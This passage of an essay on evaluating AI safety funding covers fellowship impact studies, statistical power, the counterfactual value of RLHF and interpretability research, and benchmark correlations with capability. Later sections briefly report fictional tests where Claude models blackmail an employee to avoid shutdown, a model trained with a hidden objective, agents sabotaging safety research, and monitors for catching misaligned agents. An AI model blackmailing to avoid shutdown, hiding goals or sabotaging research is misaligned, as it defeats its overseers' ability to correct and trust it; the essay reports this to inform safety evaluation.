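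An AI safety fellowship could produce the same pattern. If employers treat the fellowship as a mark of quality and hire its alumni instead of equally good candidates, narrowly getting in might greatly improve an applicant's chance of a job while adding little research. A discontinuity study that measured only employment would then report a large effect.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reported that rejection could improve scientists' work. They compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups were similar on 11 measures before the decision. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near misses had not found more money elsewhere. But missing out raised their chance of leaving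 the NIH system for good by 12.6 percentage points, and the comparison of papers covered only those who stayed.

Suppose that 100 scientists win grants and 100 just miss, that half of each group are strong and half are average, and that rejection changes nobody's ability. If all the winners stay but 25 of the average near misses give up, 50 of the remaining 75 near misses are strong, or 67%, compared with 50% of the winners. Rejection would seem to have made the near misses better, when it only drove out some of the average ones. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing weak performers from the winners until equal shares of each group remained, and the near misses still performed better.

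A later replication covering 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America gives more support to the selection explanation. As in the earlier study, near misses who reapplied published more highly cited work, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers included near misses who never reapplied. Fellowship evaluators should therefore follow everyone near the cutoff, including people who have left AI safety.

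The replication also found a smaller effect on later funding than Bol and colleagues did. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of losers later won another grant from the same funder. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. The replication estimated that the early grant itself raised the chance of winning a later one by about 3 percentage points, so most of the 11-point gap came from differences that already existed between winners and losers. If fellowships select people as effectively as these funders do, a simple comparison of accepted and rejected applicants could exaggerate the fellowships' impact several times over.

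Near misses in AI safety also find alternatives. More than a quarter of the applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort had applied before, and about a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. If a near miss joins another fellowship, the comparison measures how much better the first fellowship is than the second. If they get into the same fellowship six months later, it measures the effect of getting in sooner. Evaluators should record what each near miss did next, because a small gap could mean that the programme does little or that the alternatives do just as much.

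### What funders have learned from lotteries

Several funders have awarded grants by lottery among proposals above a quality threshold, including the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand (*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). Most of the results so far concern who receives grants. The British Academy reported greater diversity among its winners and their institutions in the first year of its trial, according to a report cited in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). In a German study cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a lottery before peer review was associated with more women among those funded and lower estimated costs.

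These results don't show whether the grants led to better research. But a lottery also creates an ideal comparison group, so a funder could find out by tracking the applicants who lost and comparing their research with the winners'. Applicants may object to lotteries less than funders expect. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a survey in which applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one.

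A lottery among all qualified applicants can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. Restricting the draw to borderline cases reduces this problem, because reviewers are least reliable on those cases. In Australian data that Haining Wang reviews, 59% of 620 successful grants would sometimes have lost if other reviewers had scored them. The US national heart institute used extra money from a stimulus act to fund 165 proposals that had missed the funding cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was not detectably different from that of 458 proposals that had met the cutoff.

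Scores still contain some information further down the ranking. Haining Wang compared ways of choosing among 10,625 papers rejected by a leading AI conference, and found that the papers with the highest average scores were cited more than papers drawn at random. A programme that ran a lottery among everyone it would normally reject would probably select weaker applicants.

### How many people a study needs

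Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a lottery with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's outcomes vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 174 people in each group, and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,272. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives an example in which an effect of a third of a standard deviation requires 142 people per group, which fits the formula.

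If about half of the near misses end up in safety jobs, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would raise the share in such jobs by 15 percentage points.

A discontinuity design needs more people because acceptance and score go together. The evaluator has to separate the effect of acceptance from the trend in scores, and most applicants tell them more about the trend. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, gives the multiplier as

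1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between acceptance and score. For evenly spread scores with the cutoff in the middle, ρ² is 0.75, so the study needs four times as many people as a lottery. For scores that follow a bell curve around the cutoff, it needs 2.75 times as many. Both figures assume that outcomes rise with scores in a straight line, so that the evaluator can use everyone. When evaluators drop people far from the cutoff to avoid relying on this, the multiplier rises to between 9 and 17, according to Deke and Dragoset's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*.

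| Effect on the share in safety jobs | Lottery, people per group | Discontinuity, 4 times as many | Discontinuity, 9 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (d = 0.3) | 174 | 697 | 1,568 |
| 10 points (d = 0.2) | 392 | 1,568 | 3,528 |
| 2.5 points (d = 0.05) | 6,272 | 25,088 | 56,448 |

A fuzzy cutoff raises the required sample sizes further. In one of McKenzie's examples, a trial with 264 people has the same chance of detecting an effect as a fuzzy discontinuity study with 6,568.

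With about 120 fellows in a MATS cohort and 120 near misses, a lottery could reliably detect an effect of about 18 percentage points. For a discontinuity study, the effect would have to be about 36 points if the study needs four times the sample of a lottery, or 54 points if it needs nine times. Few fellowships are likely to have that large an effect on people's careers, so most programmes can't learn much from a single cohort.

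Pooling ten cohorts of this size would reduce the detectable effects to about 6, 11 and 17 points. The cohorts could come from several programmes if the evaluator compares each person only with others who applied to the same programme in the same round, because a score of 80 at one fellowship may mean something different at another. In the replication of the science grant studies, the researchers used the five funded and five unfunded applicants closest to each funding line. This method would also work for mentors who rank their own candidates.

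Pooling data from several fellowships gives only their average effect. If one fellowship raises the chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points and another has no effect, a study that pools equal numbers from each would estimate an effect of 10 points. That estimate would not show a funder which programme to expand and which to cut. Pooling is therefore more useful for deciding how much to spend on fellowships in general than for choosing between them.

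Programmes can choose whom to follow up and calculate the smallest effect a study could detect before they pay for data collection, because they already have applicants' scores. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes methods for both. If information from the application forms explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes, adjusting for it reduces the required sample by about a quarter.

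Finding no significant effect does not show that a programme is useless. In the pooled example with a multiplier of four, an estimate of 6 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 14. An effect of 30 points would then be very hard to believe, but the programme could still be worthwhile or do nothing.

### What about the best applicants?

For a bootcamp with about 15 places, a discontinuity study compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth. A staff member at ML4Good objected to this method because ML4Good runs its bootcamps mainly for the three most promising participants, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Another reader raised a similar point, and Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may change more careers among applicants near the cutoff.

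A study at the cutoff can correctly find that a programme has a larger effect on borderline participants' careers and still miss most of the programme's value. Suppose a borderline participant would do one unit of good in a safety career, and the programme raises their chance of having one by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.2 units. An exceptional participant would do 20 units of good, and the programme raises their chance by only 5 points, from 90% to 95%. That adds one unit, five times as much.

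A funder deciding whether to expand a fellowship from 120 places to 140 needs to know how it affects applicants near the cutoff, but one deciding whether the fellowship should exist at all also needs to know how it affects the strongest applicants. Matching could help if some equally strong applicants went elsewhere, but if the programme accepts every outstanding applicant, there is nobody to match them with.

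Selectors may also be worse at recognising future stars than they think. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". But this is one person's judgement of a small group, and a staff member at ML4Good could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of an intake ending up in the top tenth. Still, if future stars sometimes score near the cutoff, a large enough study would include some of them.

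### Is there time to find out?

Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the drawbacks of a lottery are too great. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best people. Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, and MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

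How much mentors lose from a lottery depends on its size. Suppose MATS picks 100 fellows, filling the last 20 places at random from 40 borderline applicants. If the 20 it would otherwise have chosen are 10% more productive than the other 20, a random draw lowers average productivity in those places by 5%, so the cohort loses one fellow's worth of work. But a lottery with 20 winners and 20 losers can reliably detect only an effect of at least 44 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 14 points would take ten such cohorts. At two cohorts a year, that is five years, so Kidd's objection about time is stronger than the one about mentors.

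A discontinuity study of old applications avoids both problems. It doesn't change who gets in, and people who applied in 2024 have already had time to find jobs. An evaluator could finish looking up their careers in a few months.

A study is worth paying for if it costs less than the money it is expected to save. Suppose a programme costs $5 million a year. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that it does as much good as $8 million spent elsewhere, and a 40% chance that it does only as much as $2 million. The expected value is $5.6 million, which is more than the cost, so the funder renews the grant. A perfect study would save $3 million a year in the 40% of cases where the programme is poor, so it is worth 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million for each year of funding that it can still influence.

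Real studies make mistakes. If this one correctly identifies 70% of poor programmes but also condemns 10% of good ones, its value per year is

0.4 × 0.7 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.84 − 0.18 = $0.66 million

Suppose a quick study of existing records costs $200,000 and takes three months, and funding decisions will matter for only two more years. The study can then influence 1.75 years of spending, which is worth about $1.16 million, nearly six times its cost. A lottery that took two years to produce results would be worth nothing, even if it gave a perfect answer, because no decisions would be left to influence. With five years left, the perfect lottery would be worth $3.6 million, slightly more than the quick study's $3.1 million. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for a new lottery, but they give little reason not to study existing records.

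A study with too few people can be worthless however quickly it is finished. If it identifies only 15% of poor programmes and wrongly rates 10% of good ones as poor, the savings and losses in this example are both $0.18 million a year, so they cancel out. A study is also worthless if the funder would renew the grant whatever the result. Before paying for a study, the funder should say what result would make it spend less.

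### Consent and registering the analysis

Applicants gave programmes their details to compete for a place, not to take part in research on their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes ask past applicants for consent or document a legitimate interest in using the data, which European privacy law accepts as a basis. The analyst should use data with the names removed and publish nothing about individuals.

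Asking for consent afterwards could bring back a selection effect, because near misses who found good jobs may be more willing to agree. Future programmes can avoid this by putting a consent checkbox on the application form, which people fill in before they know the decision.

Evaluators also have many choices to make, such as how far from the acceptance cutoff to look and what counts as a safety job. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, collected 45 studies of this kind from three leading political science journals. About three times as many results fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it. Stommes et al. think this is probably because most of the studies were too small, and researchers and journals dropped results that missed the threshold. In a small study, only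 an exaggerated estimate can reach significance, so the published effects are probably too large.

A training programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result looks good. To prevent this, the programme and evaluator should publish their plan before anyone links scores to outcomes. The plan should define the main outcome, such as full-time safety work 18 months after the decision, and commit them to releasing the result. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants got in. Otherwise they may be more lenient with alumni, for example by counting a job at an AI company as safety work when it involves only a little.

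## Whether a research result would have come anyway

If a research team had never existed, somebody else would usually have found its results later. In that case, the team's counterfactual impact is how much sooner the results arrived. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay setting out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had worked on for about twenty years without publishing. If Darwin had never lived, biologists would have read about the theory at almost the same time, but they would have waited longer for the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*.

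### What a few months are worth

Let b(t) be the benefit per month of having a result at time t. If the result arrives at t₁ and would otherwise have arrived at t₂, then

value of acceleration = ∫ b(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

When b stays constant, this is the number of months gained times the value of having the result for a month.

Suppose a team finishes a test for deceptive behaviour in March, and another team would have finished the same test in June. If an AI company uses the test straight away and each month of use prevents 10 units of harm, finishing three months earlier prevents 30 units. If no model is capable of this kind of deception until the autumn, finishing earlier prevents no harm, because the company would have had the test in time anyway.

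Suppose the company has to decide once whether to release a model that would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the test would stop the release. The three months are worth 1,000 units if the decision falls in April, but nothing if it falls in February, because neither team will have finished by then. Usually nobody knows the date in advance. If the decision is equally likely to fall in any month of the next five years, there is a 3 in 60 chance that it falls between March and June, so the three months are worth 50 units.

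### Estimating the months gained

An evaluator can estimate a project's lead over its rivals by finding an independent rediscovery of the result and measuring the gap between the two dates. But a rival who reads the first paper may drop the project, so the evaluator never learns when the rival would have finished. A rival who borrows from the first paper finishes sooner than they would have alone, which makes the lead look too short.

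It can also be hard to tell whether two teams were independent. *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo's critical history of alignment research, lists three similar proposals from around 2018 for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge: Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. Losing any one of them might have made little difference to the field. But Christiano and Irving were colleagues at OpenAI, so the similarity doesn't show that either would have had the idea without the other.

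If nobody has rediscovered a result, an evaluator can estimate how much sooner the work produced it by counting the rival teams. If each rival works independently and would take 36 months on average, with the same chance of success each month, the first of n rivals would succeed after an average of 36/n months. Six rivals would therefore imply a lead of six months. Priority disputes can help narrow the estimate because they bring out dated drafts, notebooks and code that show how far each side had got.

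Problems that cost companies money attract the most competition. A reply to Ngo's post argues that solving such problems early doesn't help, because companies will solve them anyway once they become obvious. Another reply objects that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution.

Ideas that people kept secret offer a more direct measurement. Ngo reports that the researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, more than a year before it became widespread. Others found it anyway, so publishing it immediately would have brought its widespread use forward by at most about that long. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team lobbied a research group not to publicise the technique, and now doubts this made any difference.

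Another commenter suggests that researchers who keep an idea secret publish a hash of it, a short code that can later prove what they had written without revealing it now. When somebody else publishes the idea, the researchers reveal their text to show how much earlier they had it. But an idea in a private note is far less developed than a working method, and few people would make the effort to write up an idea well enough to prove anything if they had decided not to pursue it.

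If none of these records exist, an evaluator has to rely on expert judgement. The evaluator should ask experts for a range of dates when the result would otherwise have appeared, because "it would have happened anyway" could mean next month or in ten years.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The longest argument over a safety result's counterfactual impact concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a chatbot's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, and the company had a first version for language models in 2019. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF. ChatGPT drew heavy investment into AI, and critics blamed safety researchers for helping to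 start a race.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how such training might fail. A working version would let them study those failures and try more ambitious methods. Christiano also thought that RLHF had done little to speed up commercial AI, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF once they had a use for it.

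One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if other people would have done the same work, its impact must have been neutral. Christiano appears to have answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. That is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If RLHF came L months early, and each of those months brought a benefit of b and a harm of h, the net effect is L × (b − h). A shorter lead reduces the total benefit and the total harm but doesn't change which is larger.

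Christiano's defence is stronger if the benefits and harms came at different times. OpenAI's team was working on RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially". If other companies would have had it ready by the middle of 2022, the team's work gave safety researchers about three more years to study it without speeding up the chatbot market, which took off at the end of 2022. If other companies would have needed until 2024, the work made that market take off more than a year earlier.

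The early years may not have helped safety researchers much either. Christiano had expected more ambitious methods such as debate to start working with fairly small language models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. He considers this the best argument that the work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models.

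### How much did it speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who co-designed SFF's software, argued against Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of AI investment, and gave RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano first thought the figure absurd, but accepted it once Habryka explained that total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. They still disagreed about what the money did. Habryka thought it would go more directly into building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than most AI investment does, and that it would draw Google and Microsoft into a race.

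| What would have been missing | How much later powerful AI would arrive | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | a few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
| The AI safety community's contribution to AI progress | at most 24–48 months | a commenter on Ngo's post |

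Christiano's figure of a few days comes from his guess that the work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. For example, 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. The other figures are also guesses, but they conflict less than they seem to, because each row is about removing something different. Only the two ChatGPT estimates give different figures for the same event.

Habryka and Christiano disagree partly because nobody knows how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, came out a few months later, apparently without RLHF. It behaved so erratically that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. Christiano thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it.

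OpenAI's models provide a closer comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. The two models may also have differed in other ways, such as the data OpenAI used. Ngo points to another OpenAI result, in which people preferred a small RLHF model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger. The small model had trained on the preferences of the same group of people who judged it, and when a reader pressed this point, Ngo accepted that it could bring the factor of 100 "a long way down".

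Several groups published instruction-following models at about the same time as OpenAI without using reinforcement learning, which suggests a usable chatbot was not far off even without RLHF. Christiano also thinks John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something as good. Habryka doesn't count Schulman as an independent rival, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety too.

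Ngo extends this objection to the whole industry. In 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had chatbots that used RLHF, and people who had gone into AI because of safety worked on all three. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he started the company's first large language model project and then led work on its RLHF chatbot, Sparrow. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy". Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Each of these researchers could say that somebody else would have built a chatbot anyway, but that person was often another safety researcher.

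Each person's counterfactual impact can be small even when the group's is large. Suppose three safety-minded teams are building a chatbot, spaced three months apart, and the next team is two years behind the third. If only the leading team stops, the chatbot arrives three months later, but if all three stop, it arrives two and a half years later.

### Was the acceleration good or bad?

Even an agreed figure for the acceleration would not settle whether RLHF was good for safety. Suppose the whole field does 100 units of useful work a month until dangerous AI arrives, and a safety result worth 20 units a month comes three months early, a gain of 60 units. If the result also brings dangerous AI forward by a month, the field loses 100 units, for a net loss of 40. If it brings dangerous AI forward by four days, the field loses about 13 units, for a net gain of about 47. The break-even point of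 18 days is longer than Christiano's estimate for the RLHF work and shorter than the four to eight weeks implied by Habryka's lowest estimate of its share in ChatGPT.

The harm from losing a week of safety work also depends on when the field loses it. Christiano argued that accelerating AI progress by a week in 2018 did little harm, because so little safety work was being done each week. That holds if safety work grows in response to AI progress, since the acceleration then shortens an early period when little of it is being done. If the field instead grows each year as it trains more people and raises more money, regardless of AI progress, it loses a week at the end, when far more people are working.

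Christiano also argued that acceleration could have benefits. If companies hold back now, they may catch up later in a sudden rush, when they have more computing power. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, finds most of Christiano's case for RLHF convincing but thinks this argument has aged badly, because AI that improves its own software could set off the rush without extra hardware. Another reply to Ngo still defends the argument, saying that the same software improvements would go more slowly on the smaller amount of hardware available earlier.

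Marks asked Ngo for a more careful estimate of the good that alignment research had done. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals, and that the post's main claim is that people used them to rationalise work they wanted to do. Evidence about motives can help us judge whether to trust researchers' own estimates, but not whether b was larger than h.

Ngo changed his mind slightly after a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic critics, had praised an early OpenAI paper on using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to summarise text. The researchers had predicted that the method would break down if they optimised too hard against the reward model, and they measured when this happened. A team that only wanted a better product might have skipped the measurement. Ngo said this made RLHF look more like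 a reasonable bet that may have turned out badly.

### Did safety funders speed up interpretability?

Safety funders can't claim much credit for starting mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Chris Olah, who did more than anyone to found the field and coined its name, was at Google in 2015 and later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies paid for much of the early research. Companies also want it because they need to find out why a product misbehaves and because many customers distrust a system that nobody can explain.

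But companies don't always pursue research that would be useful to them. Ngo recalls that machine learning researchers firmly believed in treating networks as black boxes before Olah's work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also seem to have published more interpretability research than OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot. If customer demand drove this research, we might expect OpenAI to have published the most. This suggests that concern about safety mattered, although it could also reflect where a few researchers chose to work. Either way, it is weak evidence about the effect of grants.

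There is a better case that funders made the field grow faster. They paid for independent groups such as Timaeus and for the fellowships that trained new researchers, and Timaeus's co-founder thinks MATS probably brought the group's agenda forward by more than a year. How much time extra researchers save depends on how well they can divide the work. Suppose a problem takes 60 researcher-years and companies have 20 people on it, so it takes them three years. If funders add ten people, the work takes two years, saving 12 months. If the extra people are only half as useful, because they duplicate work or need supervision, it takes 2.4 years, saving about seven months. If companies would have hired the same ten people anyway, the funding saves no time.

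These months matter only if the results are valuable. Marks says that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress, while Ngo makes an exception for Olah's early research. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could inspect the model and its training data, and all three succeeded. One of them was not allowed to use sparse autoencoders, a leading interpretability tool, and found the objective by searching the training data instead. So the tool was useful but not necessary, at least for an objective that had left traces in the data.

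### Would a bigger model have scored as well?

Some safety problems may shrink as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far this was true of common safety benchmarks:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They did the same for 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants.
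2. They rescaled the scores and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models, known as the first principal component. This gave each model a single capability score. It accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

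They also calculated the correlation with computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
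| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups of people equally | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

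For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%. By that standard, about half the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

The way a benchmark calculates its score can affect how closely that score tracks a model's accuracy. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose Model A is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while Model B is always 80% confident and is right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B isn't. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B gets 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, so B appears to be much better calibrated. In the study,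 the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy among chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

An evaluator could use the same data to estimate what a safety technique adds. Suppose a company's score on a benchmark rises from 50 to 70, and the evaluator estimates from comparable models without the technique that a model as capable as the new one would score 65. The technique would then account for about 5 of the 20 points.

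A high correlation doesn't prove that scaling alone raised the scores, because the developers of the largest models may also do the most safety training. The base models help to rule this out, since their scores still had a correlation with capability of 69.7% on TruthfulQA and 64.2% on MT-Bench. But TruthfulQA scores rose about a quarter more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models, so the extra training may have contributed something. A successful safety technique can also create a correlation if every leading company adopts it and older, weaker models never had it.

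Safety work can be valuable even if scaling would later solve the same problem. If bigger models would fix it in two years, a solution today would be useful for those two years. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems that scaling doesn't improve or makes worse, which is sensible if fixing the others early has little benefit.

The models in the study are now old. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post that calls its assessments intuitions, says that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This fits the positive correlations of 2024 better than the negative ones, but it doesn't separate the effect of scaling from that of alignment research. When a co-author cited the study's findings in reply to Ngo in August 2026, another reader asked for data on models from 2025 and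 2026.

### When AI can do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of research, including research on AI. This gives every project a new rival. If other people would find a result at t₂ and an AI system would find it at t₃, the lead becomes

lead = min(t₂, t₃) − t₁

Suppose a team can finish a project today that other people would finish in 36 months. If an AI model could do the project 12 months from now, the team's lead falls to 12 months. But somebody would also have to think of the question, pay for the computing power and check the answer. If there is a 50% chance of that, the expected lead is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 36 = 24 months.

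Research that produces a result only slightly sooner can still be valuable if the field needs that result within the year. This may be true of work on making AIs that do research trustworthy. Marks describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, which works only if the current generation doesn't sabotage the research. If it would, people can't rely on it to develop the missing safeguard later.

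Leads will probably shrink fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Marks's example of a harder task is investigating an incident and writing an accurate report of what happened. No simple score shows whether such a report is right, so it is harder to train a model to write one or to know when to rely on what it writes.

Funders can try to make AI models better at alignment research, but Ngo thinks this would repeat the history of RLHF. Such models would probably be better at capabilities research too, and Ngo suspects that an earlier attempt to automate alignment research could have produced today's reasoning models sooner. If both kinds of research speed up equally, safety researchers finish sooner, but so do the people building dangerous systems. The gain for safety would then depend on how much AI labour goes to each kind of research.

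AI could also improve the estimates. An evaluator could give the problem to a model whose training data ends before the result appeared and see whether it finds the answer. Success would suggest that the result was easy to reach from existing knowledge. But the test would make many discoveries look easier than they were, because whoever writes the prompt already knows which question to ask.

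## Whether safety work changes what AI companies do

A safety result, even an early one, can change a model's behaviour only if an AI company uses it in training or in a release decision. When the result comes from an outside team, the team usually has to publish it and somebody at the company has to test it first. Even a result that a company uses may have no counterfactual impact, because customers, regulators or rivals might have forced the company to fix the problem anyway.

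Suppose a coding agent deletes files it shouldn't in 10% of tasks, and a new training method cuts this to 2%. Customers hate losing files, so without the new method the company would have found some other fix that got the rate down to 3%. If r₀ is the rate with no fix, r₁ the rate with the new method and r′ the rate with whatever the company would have used instead, then

measured effect = r₀ − r₁ = 8 points

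counterfactual effect = r′ − r₁ = 1 point

If customers would have taken six months to complain, the method gets credit for 8 points during those months and 1 point afterwards. The two figures are closer when customers can't see the problem. For example, a method for catching an agent that secretly sabotages safety research might have no commercial substitute, in which case r′ equals r₀.

Publication and testing are the easiest steps to observe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It has also looked for weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents. These partnerships show that outside safety work reaches the companies' internal tests, but not whether the results altered a model or delayed a release.

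Some testing would now happen without METR. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government signed agreements in May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August, the White House agreed on a voluntary framework with the leading companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the government has not published the rules, so outsiders can't easily tell which tests a company runs by choice.

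### What companies were expected to research anyway

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams tried to predict which safety research would depend on outside money. They sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, then asked whether each type would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

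| Research area | Papers | Expected attention from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Improving training from human feedback | 31 | stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | stays high |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | some growth |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | some growth |
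| Controlling AIs that may be misaligned | 0 | some growth |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical guarantees | 2 | stays low |
| Demonstrations of misalignment ("model organisms") | 1 | stays low |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | stays low |

Human feedback ranked first because it makes chatbots more helpful, which customers will pay for. Demonstrations of misalignment could hurt a company by alarming the public, encouraging regulation and making the company liable for a danger it had known about.

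Two years later, that second prediction looks wrong for at least one company. Anthropic has published tests in which its own models use blackmail, and has used these tests to compare safety techniques. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic pioneered such demonstrations. They also expected companies to study power-seeking more once models began to show it. A funder who still treated the area as neglected in 2026 would probably underestimate the chance of duplicating a company's work.

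Control research may be a better example of companies adopting outside research. It aims to keep even a misaligned model from doing harm, for instance by having a weaker, trusted model check its code. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it and only one paper anywhere that used the term, by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and others, but expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitoring systems for METR to attack. But the companies were also giving agents far more work by then, and would have wanted a way to catch expensive mistakes even without the research. The research may have made the monitors better at catching deliberate sabotage without being the reason they exist.

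Paper counts are only a rough guide to how much safety research companies do, because companies keep some of it private, particularly on robustness, where publication could help attackers. Outside funding can also be useful in areas where companies already do a lot of work. For example, a company has an incentive to write safety evaluations that its own models will pass, so an independent evaluator may add something even if the company already runs hundreds of tests.

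### Training a model with and without a technique

A company can train the same model twice, once with a safety technique and once without, which no outside funder can do. The two copies start out identical, so there is no selection effect, and the results arrive in weeks instead of years.

Anthropic ran such comparisons after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads emails revealing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can then blackmail the employee to try to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it.

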